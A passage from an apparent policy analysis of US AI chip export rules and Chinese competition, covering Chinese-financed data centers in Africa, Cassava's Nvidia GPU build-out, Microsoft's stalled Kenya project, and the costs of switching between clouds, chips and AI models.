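- In 2018, Nigeria agreed to borrow $328 million from the Export-Import Bank of China for the second phase of a national government network, with Huawei as the contractor.
- In 2019, Kenya secured 17.5 billion shillings (about $173 million) in low-interest Chinese finance for a Huawei data center and smart-city systems in Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi.
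- In 2021, Senegal opened a national data center in Diamniadio, outside Dakar, with a Chinese loan and Huawei equipment.

Nigeria's debt office gives the standard terms of the country's Chinese loans from this period as 2.5 percent interest over 20 years, with no repayment of principal for the first seven. When Nigeria sold 12-year dollar bonds in November 2018, it had to pay 8.75 percent. On $328 million, the yearly interest would be:

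Chinese loan: 2.5 percent × $328 million = $8.2 million

Bond: 8.75 percent × $328 million = $28.7 million

If Nigeria had borrowed the whole amount at the start, it would have saved about $144 million in interest over those seven years, or 44 percent of the loan. A US supplier without subsidized finance would have had to offer a very large discount to match that saving.

The Export-Import Bank of China also generally requires borrowers to spend at least half of a low-interest loan on Chinese goods and services, so a government that takes the loan has largely chosen its supplier already. All three projects predate the first broad US controls on AI chips in October 2022, so those controls can't have caused them.

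Chinese lenders have become more cautious since then. Their new loans to Africa fell from more than $28 billion in 2016 to less than $5 billion in 2023, according to Boston University's database. Huawei may not be able to offer the same terms for an AI data center today.

### Senegal's Olympic cloud

Alibaba built a private cloud for the Youth Olympic Games, which Dakar hosted in late 2026. It handled ticketing, visa applications and competition results, and Senegal is keeping it as a national cloud. The state-owned company SENUM will operate it from its data center in Diamniadio, according to allAfrica's *Le cloud des JOJ deviendra une plateforme nationale après les Jeux* (2026). Senegal opened that data center in 2021 with a Chinese loan.

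Senegal probably never held an open contest between Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft. allAfrica's *Alibaba accompagne le pays dans le développement de son cloud national* (2026) describes a partnership between Alibaba, the Senegalese state, the local organizers and the International Olympic Committee (IOC). Alibaba is one of the IOC's worldwide sponsors, according to its press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Alibaba Brings Cloud and AI to the First Youth Olympic Games* (2026). It has been the cloud services sponsor since 2017, so it was already the obvious supplier eight years before the AI Diffusion Rule.

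The price is not public, but Liu Guohua, who runs Alibaba's private cloud business, said the project might just break even, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Cloud Powers Africa’s First Olympic Event*. Liu said foreign customers may bring in less than 5 percent of that business's revenue, though they receive close to half of its investment. Alibaba is evidently willing to accept low profits now to win foreign governments as long-term customers, and it would have that incentive under any US export policy.

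The project also needed few AI chips. Liu told reporters that the core systems ran little AI because of the cost, according to the Chinese business outlet Caijing. The harder problems were unreliable electricity and networks, so Alibaba set up two sites, in Dakar and the coastal town of Saly, so that either could take over if the other failed. Liu hopes to turn the platform into an AI cloud for Senegal and its neighbors within two to three years. Senegal would then need a supply of AI chips, and US rules could start to affect the project.

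### Cassava and other Nvidia projects

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean telecoms billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is the most prominent African company building AI data centers. Its Cape Town site has more than 2,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip Nvidia makes (Bannier 2026, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). Cassava plans to install 12,000 Nvidia GPUs at five African sites and hopes to reach 40,000 by 2030.

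Customers filled Cassava's existing capacity faster than the company had expected. The Cape Town site is full, and Cassava wants to raise up to $1 billion, mostly for more Nvidia chips, according to Popa's *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (2026). New Zimbabwe's *Masiyiwa’s Cassava taps Silicon Valley’s Graphiant to secure African networks* (2026) puts the 12,000-GPU expansion at $720 million, or $60,000 per GPU. At that rate, $1 billion would pay for about 17,000 GPUs, and 40,000 GPUs would cost $2.4 billion.

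Rental prices also suggest that AI chips are scarce in Africa. In May 2026, renting one H100 there cost about $13.55 an hour, against a world average of $7.32, according to allAfrica's *Africa's AI Future Hinges On Smaller, Local Data Centres* (2026). Sarah Rees, whose company tracks these prices, blames limited supply and expensive energy, but energy can explain only a small part of the $6.23 difference. Even if an H100 and its cooling used 2 kilowatts at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 50 cents an hour.

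That shortage gave Chinese suppliers an opportunity, but they don't appear to have taken it. Huawei's cloud service with Ascend 950 chips didn't open to overseas customers until November 30, 2026. An African company that needs cheaper computing power can rent it in Europe if the law allows it and the distance doesn't make the service too slow for its users. It can also run Chinese open-weight models on Cassava's Nvidia chips, so choosing American hardware doesn't commit it to American models.

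Other projects in the region are following Cassava's example. The South African provider Stratos Lab and its partners are installing just over 400 Nvidia B300 GPUs, according to *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* (Moyo, 2026). MTN, Africa's largest mobile operator, plans AI-ready data centers in South Africa and Nigeria with a UAE investor.

Egypt is the best test of US terms, because it needed licenses for advanced chips and had a detailed offer from Huawei. In September 2026, Cassava and Vodafone Egypt launched a service that rents Nvidia GPUs to Egyptian businesses and government bodies (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*). They are also working with the Egyptian manufacturer Elsewedy Electric on a $1 billion data center project, apparently the Nvidia-based one that Egypt announced that month. The license requirement hasn't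 kept American technology out of Egypt, though Egypt could still buy from Huawei as well.

### Microsoft's stalled project in Kenya

In May 2024, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion data center in Olkaria, Kenya, that would run on geothermal power and host a new Microsoft cloud region. They planned to start with 100 megawatts and eventually reach 1 gigawatt. The first phase was due to open in May 2026, but construction had not started by September 2025.

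Kenya's president, William Ruto, blamed a lack of electricity for the stalled data center, saying the country would have to switch off half its power to run it. Kenya can generate about 3,000 megawatts and uses about 2,400 at peak times. The full campus would have needed a third of the country's capacity, but the first phase would have needed about 3 percent, so a national power shortage doesn't explain why the first phase stalled.

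Money is a better explanation. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026) reports that Microsoft and G42 wanted the Kenyan government to commit to paying for a set amount of computing capacity each year, and that talks broke down when the government would not guarantee enough. Semafor reports that the Kenyan treasury never approved the funding. Sandy Okoth, an official at the government's investment agency, said the guarantees would have made taxpayers liable for a private investment.

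The Chinese loan for Konza also puts taxpayers at risk, since Kenya has to repay it even if few customers use the data center. But the loan had low interest rates and gave the government its own facility, while Microsoft asked the government to commit to years of payments for a facility it wouldn't own. A government with little money could reasonably prefer the loan.

The Kenyan government says the Microsoft project is still alive. It is also discussing a 60-megawatt data center with a local developer, EcoCloud, according to Quartz (2026). In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still described the Microsoft project as the company's most stalled in Africa. None of these reports blames US chip rules, and no Chinese company is known to have taken the project over. If anything, strict US terms helped create the project. G42 had agreed to remove Chinese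 equipment as part of its partnership with Microsoft, and the Kenyan project was the partners' first together.

### Whether the caps would have limited African buyers

This table compares African projects with the AI Diffusion Rule's ordinary country cap of 790 million TPP, assuming every GPU has 40,000 TPP, as a GB200 does. The GPU numbers for Egypt and Morocco are rough estimates based on Cassava's figure of 40,000 GPUs for a little over 100 megawatts.

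| Project | GPUs | TPP | Compared with the country cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratos Lab, South Africa | 400 | 16 million | 2% |
| Cassava, Cape Town | 2,000 | 80 million | 10% |
| Cassava's plan, average per country | 2,400 | 96 million | 12% |
| Egypt, 200 megawatts | 80,000 | 3,200 million | 4 times |
| Casablanca, Morocco, 500 megawatts | 200,000 | 8,000 million | 10 times |

Stratos Lab could have bought its chips under the small-order exception of 26.9 million TPP a year. Cassava would have needed a license if it had bought all its Cape Town GPUs in one year, but BIS would have presumed approval because South Africa was far below its cap. Even if Cassava had put all 12,000 of its planned GPUs in one country, they would have used only 61 percent of that country's cap.

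The caps would have limited two of these projects. In *NVIDIA Confirms Morocco in Two African AI Compute Projects* (2026), Whitehead reports plans for a 500-megawatt site near Casablanca. A company with national status could have built a project the size of Egypt's under the rule's 2027 ceiling, but the Moroccan one would have exceeded even that. Both are still plans, and Kenya's experience gives reason to doubt that all the announced capacity will be built. Chinese suppliers would also have had trouble replacing the chips, because the Moroccan site would need the computing power of about 500,000 H100s, more than half of Huawei's likely output for 2026.

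Small buyers such as universities had more to fear from the exception's exclusion of sales through distributors than from either limit.

### The comparison with 5G

Huawei built its position in Africa with networks that came before 5G, and by common estimates it supplied around 70 percent of the continent's 4G equipment. Microsoft and Oracle, however, both pointed to 5G as a warning. Microsoft wrote in 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would help China repeat its "rapid ascent in 5G telecommunications a decade ago", but operators didn't launch commercial 5G until about 2019.

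Huawei won that business for three reasons. It charged less than its main rivals, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland. It could offer customers financing through the China Development Bank, which gave it a $10 billion credit line for foreign buyers in 2004 and raised the line to $30 billion in 2009. It also faced no large American competitor for most of this period. The French company Alcatel bought the US network maker Lucent in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its network business to Nokia Siemens Networks in 2011.

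US export rules played no part in this history. A Kenyan operator, for example, could buy base stations from Ericsson without facing a US quota. The major restrictions Washington imposed in 2019 limited what American companies could sell to Huawei. Even Glueck, who calls 5G a warning about US policy failure, attributes Huawei's gains to aggressive pricing and state-backed finance. The example therefore doesn't show that strict US terms drive customers to China.

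The move from 4G to 5G supports the fear that customers will stay with their existing supplier. Early 5G networks used 4G equipment to set up connections, and different manufacturers' equipment often worked poorly together, so operators had a strong reason to buy 5G from their 4G supplier. Replacing everything is expensive. When the United States told its small carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, the government put the cost at about $5 billion. Operators can limit their dependence by using two suppliers, though, and Kenya's Safaricom worked with both Nokia and Huawei when it introduced 5G in 2021.

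Most African buyers would have kept several American suppliers under the caps, whereas they never had several for mobile networks. But for a project like Casablanca's, opponents of the caps could fairly argue that a US company forbidden to sell is no more use to a customer than one that doesn't exist.

### The American AI exports program

The Trump administration has also tried to compete with Chinese finance directly. In July 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which supports groups of companies that offer the whole AI stack as one package. US officials present an approved package to foreign buyers as a standing offer, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*. The law firm Baker Botts says the companies get faster export license reviews and priority access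 to federal credit.

The order told agencies to use the tools they already had, such as loans and guarantees from the US Export-Import Bank and investment or political risk insurance from the Development Finance Corporation. It provided no new fund. According to Steptoe, an interagency body called the Economic Diplomacy Action Group coordinates this support for suitable deals. In Kenya, credit would be more useful than a faster license, because the government and Microsoft disagreed over who should carry the financial risk. A US guarantee could have covered some of that risk.

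By early December 2026, it was too soon for the program to have changed what any African customer bought. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes delays and confusion before the program began accepting proposals on April 1. By July it had received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). In November the Commerce Department selected a first group of 33 packages, and companies could apply for help with specific sales from November 30, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026).

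The AI Exports Program's future results will also be hard to interpret. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Cassava was buying Nvidia chips before the program accepted its first proposal. If one of the 33 packages supplies Cassava's next data center, the program will deserve credit only if its financing made the purchase possible, bigger or faster.

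## How hard it is to switch clouds, chips and models

Opponents of strict US terms argue that customers who go to Chinese providers will not come back. That depends on the switching cost, meaning the money, time and risk involved in moving work from one provider to another. But a high switching cost would also keep customers from leaving Amazon or Microsoft, so the argument holds only if customers can leave easily but would find it hard to return.

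### What a customer has to redo

Switching costs differ greatly between the layers of the AI stack. The times in this table are rough, and some come from a single company's experience:

| Layer | What the customer has to redo | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a model over the internet | Change a few settings, retest the answers | Hours to weeks |
| Packaged applications | Replace programs, convert files, retrain staff | Months to years |
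| Stored data | Copy it to the new provider | Days to weeks |
| Provider-specific services | Rewrite and test code | Weeks to years |
| Staff skills | Learn the new provider's tools | Months |
| AI chips and their software | Adapt and tune programs for the new chip | About three months or more |

Changing models is easiest for a customer that only uses a model over the internet. DeepSeek and Alibaba accept requests in the format OpenAI made popular, so a programmer can often switch by changing a web address, an access key and the model's name. Testing takes longer, because a prompt that works well with one model may work badly with another. A bank, for example, would want to check the new model's answers before its customers see them. A bank that has fine-tuned a closed model can't take the tuned model with it when it switches, though it can reuse its training examples.

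Packaged applications are much harder to leave. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority investigated the cloud market for almost two years, and its *Summary of final decision* (2025) concludes that customers are "unable or unwilling" to give up several Microsoft products, including Windows Server, the SQL Server database and its office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein decided in April 2024 to move about 30,000 government computers from Microsoft Office to the free program LibreOffice, and it was still finishing the move at the end of 2025.

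Customers can run much of Microsoft's software on a rival's cloud, but it often costs more there. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged Amazon and Google more for a product than it charged its own cloud customers. Since 2019, Microsoft's license terms have also limited customers' ability to move licenses they already own to Amazon, Google or Alibaba. A company that depends on Windows servers therefore has a reason unrelated to export rules to avoid Alibaba Cloud.

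Moving stored data is mostly a matter of time and fees. A petabyte is a million gigabytes, or 8 × 10^15 bits. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits per second, copying it would take:

8 × 10^15 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

Cloud providers have traditionally charged "egress fees" for taking data out. To see whether these fees keep customers from leaving, the CMA multiplied the amount of data each UK customer stored by the provider's list price for moving it. The CMA's *Appendix M* puts the average cost of moving everything once at no more than 10 percent of a year's bill. Smaller customers would generally pay a larger share. The calculation leaves out discounts and the cost of moving data more than once while running both clouds. Oracle objected that a percentage hides the "sticker shock" of a $10 million fee.

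Cloud providers are now dropping these fees. In March 2026, Amazon and Microsoft agreed to stop charging them to UK customers who switch even one service to another provider, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). The Stack's *AWS, Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword* reports that Microsoft says it has already abolished them worldwide for customers changing clouds.

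The hardest part of switching clouds is usually rewriting software. Every big provider sells databases, login systems and analysis tools that work a little differently from its rivals', so an application that uses them won't run elsewhere unchanged. For the CMA's *Cloud Services Market Investigation Qualitative Customer Research Final Report* (2024), the research firm Jigsaw interviewed 60 people at 50 medium-sized and large UK cloud customers. The difficulty they mentioned most often was the amount of code they would have to rewrite. A healthcare company that moved programs from Microsoft's cloud to IBM's found that some components needed upgrades on one cloud but not the other, even though the software was supposed to be the same.

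Customers can make switching easier by planning ahead. One startup keeps a full description of its computer setup as code, so it can rebuild everything on another cloud automatically. Its technology chief thought that two or three people could complete the move in a week. But staying this flexible means avoiding many of the services that make a particular cloud attractive, or doing extra work to use them.

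Staff also need to learn the new provider's tools and vocabulary. An online retailer told Jigsaw that a move it had expected to take one month took about three. A media company needed around four months to move from Amazon to Google and lost two months of work on its own products, even though Google helped pay for consultants. Both moves were between American clouds that many engineers already know. A company in Nairobi might find fewer people with experience of Alibaba Cloud, although Huawei and Alibaba both run training programs abroad.

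Raw computing power is an exception. The same startup rents AI chips from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and several smaller companies, and its software chooses among them by price and availability. This works because a training job needs few of a cloud's special services, and the providers offer similar Nvidia chips. US chip rules therefore apply most directly to work that customers can move easily, as long as they stay on Nvidia hardware.

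### How often customers switch

Few cloud customers switch completely. The CMA obtained spending records for UK customers from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and excluded those who spent less than $1,000 a year. It counted a customer as switching if its spending with one provider fell by at least 85 percent in a year and its spending with another rose by at least 60 percent of that drop. For example, a customer that cut its Microsoft spending from $10,000 to nothing would count if it spent at least $6,000 more with Amazon.

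The CMA's *Appendix H* gives these results:

| Year | Customers who switched | All customers | Share of customers | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 41 | 36,310 | 0.11% | 0.008% |
| 2021 | 38 | 42,325 | 0.09% | 0.009% |
| 2022 | 41 | 47,031 | 0.09% | 0.13% |

The true numbers are probably higher. The CMA matched customers by name, so it missed some whose names differed between two providers' records. It also missed moves that took several years, which large companies are most likely to need. An earlier version of the CMA analysis put the rate at about 0.9 percent of customers a year, nine times the final figure. Even at that rate, fewer than 5 percent of customers would switch over five years.

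Customers may rarely switch providers because they are satisfied, even if switching isn't difficult. Most of the people Jigsaw interviewed saw little to gain from changing providers. A senior engineer at a leisure company thought a move would be "a good seven figure project". He could imagine moving only if something dramatic happened, such as Chinese owners buying Microsoft and shutting down its cloud.

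The UK figures also don't directly cover Chinese providers, because the CMA had comparable data only for the three American ones. British customers were choosing between similar companies and faced no limits on their access to chips. A Malaysian developer that can't get the chips it needs has a much stronger reason to leave than a British retailer that is mildly dissatisfied with its bill. The UK evidence is most useful for judging the effect of a small compliance burden, which customers would weigh against other ordinary business costs.

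Some companies switch when the savings are large enough. An IT company that Jigsaw interviewed moved from Amazon to Google for £300,000 of free credits over two years, even though it had to rework some of its AI services. GoTo in Indonesia moved to Chinese clouds while it was cutting costs. These cases suggest that a provider can win customers from a rival by paying for the move or by charging much less afterwards.

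### Adding a second cloud

A customer can give work to a second provider without leaving its first. The CMA's *Appendix I* finds that 7.5 percent of UK customers used at least two of the three big American clouds in 2023, while about 0.1 percent switched in a typical year. The customers using more than one were mostly large and accounted for 40.8 percent of all spending. Only about 2 percent of customers spending less than $10,000 a year used more than one cloud, compared with more than half of those spending over $20 million.

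Industry surveys give much higher figures. The software company Flexera reported in 2024 that 89 percent of the organizations it surveyed used several clouds. Part of the gap arises because Flexera also counts private clouds, which serve a single organization. Large companies are also more likely than small ones to answer such surveys. The CMA's billing records are better evidence of what customers pay for, though a company that spends just $1,000 on a second cloud still counts as using two.

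Customers with two clouds spent about 80 percent of their cloud budget on the main one. If customers in Riyadh or Jakarta behave the same way, a Chinese provider could win work from many customers of American providers without taking over any of their main systems. This loss wouldn't show up in a count of customers who leave, but counting every customer that signs with Alibaba would exaggerate it, because most of that customer's spending may still go to Microsoft.

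### What the EU Data Act changes

European Union law has made it easier to leave a cloud provider. The Data Act, whose main rules took effect on September 12, 2025, gives customers the right to switch even if they have agreed to stay for a minimum period. This right also covers contracts signed before that date (DLA Piper, 2025). A provider can require no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the transition within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible.

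Until January 12, 2027, providers may charge customers no more than what the switch costs the provider, according to RPC's *The EU Data Act is live*. After that, they may not charge for switching at all. They can still impose a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early, so a company that has promised to spend $30 million over three years may have to pay to leave.

The old provider has to take reasonable steps to help the customer switch, such as providing documentation and technical support, but it doesn't have to rebuild the customer's system on the new cloud (Faegre Drinker, 2025). The law removes fees that were usually a small part of the total cost of switching, and the customer still has to pay engineers to rewrite its software.

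The Data Act treats American and Chinese providers alike. It applies to any provider that serves EU customers, wherever it is based, according to Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*. A German company can use it to move from Amazon to Alibaba's Frankfurt data centers, or back. Customers in Malaysia, Kenya and the Gulf don't have these rights, but they benefit when a provider drops its fees worldwide.

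### Nvidia's software and Huawei's

Moving AI programs from Nvidia to Huawei chips is a different problem from moving between clouds. Most AI developers write in PyTorch, a free set of programming tools. PyTorch relies on a lower layer of software to turn its commands into instructions for a particular chip. For Nvidia chips that layer is CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia hardware, and for Huawei chips it is CANN.

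Nvidia's CUDA software is valuable mainly because so many people have built on it. *Stack battles* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes a cycle in which developers write for CUDA because most AI computing power comes from Nvidia chips, and customers buy Nvidia chips because the software already works on them. A company that leaves CUDA has to rewrite some code, give up libraries that programmers have tuned for years, and accept not knowing how fast its programs will run.

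Huawei has tried to make this easier in several ways:

- A plug-in called torch_npu lets standard PyTorch programs run on Ascend chips, so developers can keep the tools they know.
- Huawei supports ONNX, an open format for AI models. ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* explains that this helps developers train a model on other hardware and then run it on Ascend.
- The newest version of CANN lets programmers organize their code much as they would in CUDA, according to Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 950PR just won over Chinese customers by mimicking CUDA*.

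These tools work best for ordinary programs. A company that trains large models usually also has "kernels", small pieces of code tuned for one type of chip. It has to rewrite these for Ascend, change how the chips exchange data, and check that the model still learns properly. The only sign of a mistake may be that the model learns slightly worse, and finding the cause can take weeks.

In 2025, an executive at a leading Chinese technology company expected a move to Huawei to disrupt AI development for about three months, according to *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia*. In 2026, a researcher estimated that moving an established operation to Huawei's Ascend chips would add at least 50 percent to a project's time and cost, according to *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready*. At that rate, a one-year project with a budget of $2 million would take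 at least 18 months and cost at least $3 million.

Each estimate comes from one person, and both concern companies in China, where Huawei can send engineers to help. A developer in Jakarta might wait longer for support. Switching should get easier as more companies publish software that works on Ascend and as AI gets better at rewriting code. *LiveCANNBench* (2026) tests AI on more than 400 programming tasks from real CANN projects. The CMA expects AI coding agents to reduce the work of switching clouds too, "at least to a degree".

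### Who has moved to Chinese chips

DeepSeek shows that a determined company can run a model on Chinese chips. By December 2026, it was handling a substantial part of the traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. During two hours for which it published figures, a typical user waited about 0.3 seconds for an answer to begin, and each answer then arrived at roughly 138 tokens (word fragments) per second, much faster than anyone can read, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). But most of the text that users sent was already in the system's temporary memory, so these speeds may not apply to other kinds of work.

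To get there, DeepSeek had to optimize its kernels, communication between chips, memory use and task scheduling. It has published the resulting software for anyone to use, so a ministry that wants to run a DeepSeek model on Ascend chips doesn't have to repeat all of that work. A company with its own unusual model would still have to do much of it.

The same software also runs on Nvidia chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026) reports. This makes it easier both to leave Nvidia and to return. An operator that installs Ascend chips because it can't get a US license could move its DeepSeek service to Nvidia chips once the license arrives. It would lose some of its hardware spending but wouldn't have to rebuild its software from scratch.

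Huawei has done similar work on vLLM, a widely used free program for running models. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that Huawei contributed a plug-in mechanism to vLLM. The Chinese developer MiniMax also works with Huawei to run its models on Ascend.

Developers have been slower to switch to Chinese chips for training models than for running them. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, June 2026) reported that Chinese chips were widely used to run models, but that no top Chinese model was known to have gone through the first and most demanding stage of training on them. The food delivery company Meituan has since trained its large LongCat-2.0 model entirely on a Chinese computing cluster, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Nvidia chips*. Developers can therefore leave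 Nvidia for training too, although most leading ones have not done so.

All of these companies are Chinese. US controls limit which Nvidia chips they can buy, and Beijing encourages them to use domestic ones, so they have strong reasons to put up with the difficulties. A Kenyan or Emirati company that can still get Nvidia chips has little reason to do the same. If it used Ascend chips, it would also face a legal risk that better software can't remove. US guidance on the chips discouraged even Chinese companies with large overseas businesses from using them, according to Wccftech's *China's tech titans aren't buying Huawei chips due to overheating issues*.

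Most cloud customers never deal with CUDA or CANN. A retailer that sends questions to a model over the internet doesn't need to know which chip the model runs on. If Huawei Cloud offers DeepSeek on Ascend chips at a good price, Huawei's engineers have already done the difficult work of getting the model to run on those chips, and the retailer can switch to it almost as easily as to any other provider. CUDA therefore ties model developers to Nvidia more than it ties ordinary customers to American clouds.

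### Chinese models on other companies' clouds

A customer can adopt a Chinese model without adopting a Chinese cloud or chip. Alibaba and DeepSeek let anyone download and run many of their models, and Amazon and Microsoft both offer DeepSeek models on their clouds. A Malaysian startup could run Alibaba's Qwen on Google's cloud, possibly on Nvidia chips. It would pay Google for the computing, and Alibaba might earn nothing.

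Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Qwen for its customer service system because it was good, fast and cheap. Airbnb also uses OpenAI's models and has long been a major Amazon cloud customer. The company is based in California, and no US export rule restricted its access to American models, so its choice of Qwen can't be a reaction to the AI Diffusion Rule.

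Chinese models are now popular far beyond China. Bruegel describes DeepSeek as rapidly becoming one of the most popular in the world, citing June 2026 rankings from OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many models. OpenRouter's users aren't typical, because they have chosen a service that makes it easy to change models. Companies with large contracts with OpenAI or Google mostly don't appear in its rankings.

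The best regional figures are Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's share of AI use, published in January 2026 and based on the second half of 2025:

| Place | DeepSeek's estimated share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Ethiopia, Zimbabwe | Under 20% |

Microsoft also estimated that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It cited the model's open license, free chatbot, promotion, and partnerships with companies such as Huawei as reasons. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek and had to estimate these shares from its own data, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

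DeepSeek's share by country gives some support to opponents of strict US terms. Its share outside China is highest in Belarus, Cuba and Russia, where the leading American AI companies restrict or don't offer their services. People there turned to a Chinese model when they couldn't easily get an American one. These countries also have closer political ties with China, which may explain part of DeepSeek's higher share. But the AI Diffusion Rule would have had a very different effect in Ethiopia or Zimbabwe, where people could have kept using American chatbots.

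Users outside those countries mostly say they chose a Chinese model for its price and performance. Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025) recommends that American developers respond with open models that cost less to run. AI Singapore probably chose Qwen for its ability in Southeast Asian languages. Some users also want a model they can run on their own computers, so their data stays with them. None of these reasons depends on US chip rules.

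Downloading a model also avoids some worries about China. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 over how it handled users' data, but a company that runs DeepSeek's model on a European cloud doesn't have to send its data to DeepSeek. The company still depends on DeepSeek for new versions, and the model may have political bias from its training, but switching to another open model is fairly easy.

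Using a Chinese model could lead customers to a Chinese cloud later. Alibaba does not offer some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, for download and instead sells access to them through Alibaba Cloud. A developer who is happy with a free Qwen model may eventually pay for a larger one there. This is a reason to track whether Qwen users become Alibaba Cloud customers, but treating each download as a customer would greatly overstate how many have.

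### When a small burden can decide

Whether a compliance burden is worth escaping depends on how much it costs to leave. Take an invented company that spends $10 million a year on an American cloud. US rules add 2 percent to its bill, and moving to a Chinese provider would cost $4 million. Over five years:

Cost of the burden: 2 percent × $10 million × 5 = $1 million

Cost of moving: $4 million

The company would lose $3 million by moving just to avoid the burden. If the Chinese provider instead charged 20 percent less than the American one's basic price, the result would be different:

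Savings from the lower price: 20 percent × $10 million × 5 = $10 million

After paying for the move, the company would be $6 million better off, even without counting the burden it avoided. It would break even with a total saving of 8 percent of its $10 million yearly bill, which over five years equals the $4 million cost of moving. Avoiding a 2 percent burden would save only a quarter of that. If data transfer fees made up $500,000 of the moving cost, abolishing them would lower the break-even saving only to 7 percent.

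A burden can still lead a customer to switch if it is already close to leaving. If the Chinese provider's price were 7 percent lower, the company would stay without the burden but leave with it, because the total saving would rise to 9 percent. The provider could also pay for most of the move by offering $3 million in free credits. The remaining cost would be $1 million, and the company would break even just by avoiding the 2 percent burden.

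If the same company were starting a new project and hadn't written any code, it would have almost nothing to move and wouldn't have to spend the $4 million. If two providers offered similar prices and services, a 2 percent burden could determine which one it picked. A six-month delay could matter even more, because the company might lose customers while it waited.

The advantage would be smaller if the new project had to work closely with the company's existing systems. A bank that keeps its customer records on Microsoft's cloud would find it simpler to build its next application there too. If the project depended on software written for Nvidia chips, moving it to Ascend chips would take extra work even though the project is new. A startup that only needs to call a model would have neither problem.

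New work quickly becomes a large part of a growing market. UK cloud spending rose by nearly 30 percent a year between 2020 and 2024, according to the CMA. At 30 percent growth, a market is 2.2 times as large after three years:

1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2

Spending in the third year would then be more than double what customers spent at the start. A provider could keep every customer and still lose its lead if most of the new work went elsewhere. Much of this growth comes from existing customers adding work with their current provider, but not all of it does, and some customers have never used a cloud before.

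The AI Diffusion Rule's quantity caps would have limited new chips but not those already installed. A developer in Malaysia could have kept running its existing Nvidia systems and would have needed another supplier only to expand beyond the limit. Switching costs protect American companies least when a customer is expanding, which is when the cap would have applied. A 2 percent compliance cost on an existing system is much less likely to make a customer leave.

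Once a new project is running, the same switching costs discourage the customer from leaving the provider it chose. The 2023 *Cloud services market study final report* from Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, led to the CMA's investigation. It warned that barriers to switching could help the market leaders entrench their positions. In most countries those leaders are American. But Alibaba opened data centers in Malaysia seven years before Amazon did, and a Malaysian company that built its systems on Alibaba Cloud in 2018 now has the same reasons to stay as a British company that chose Microsoft.
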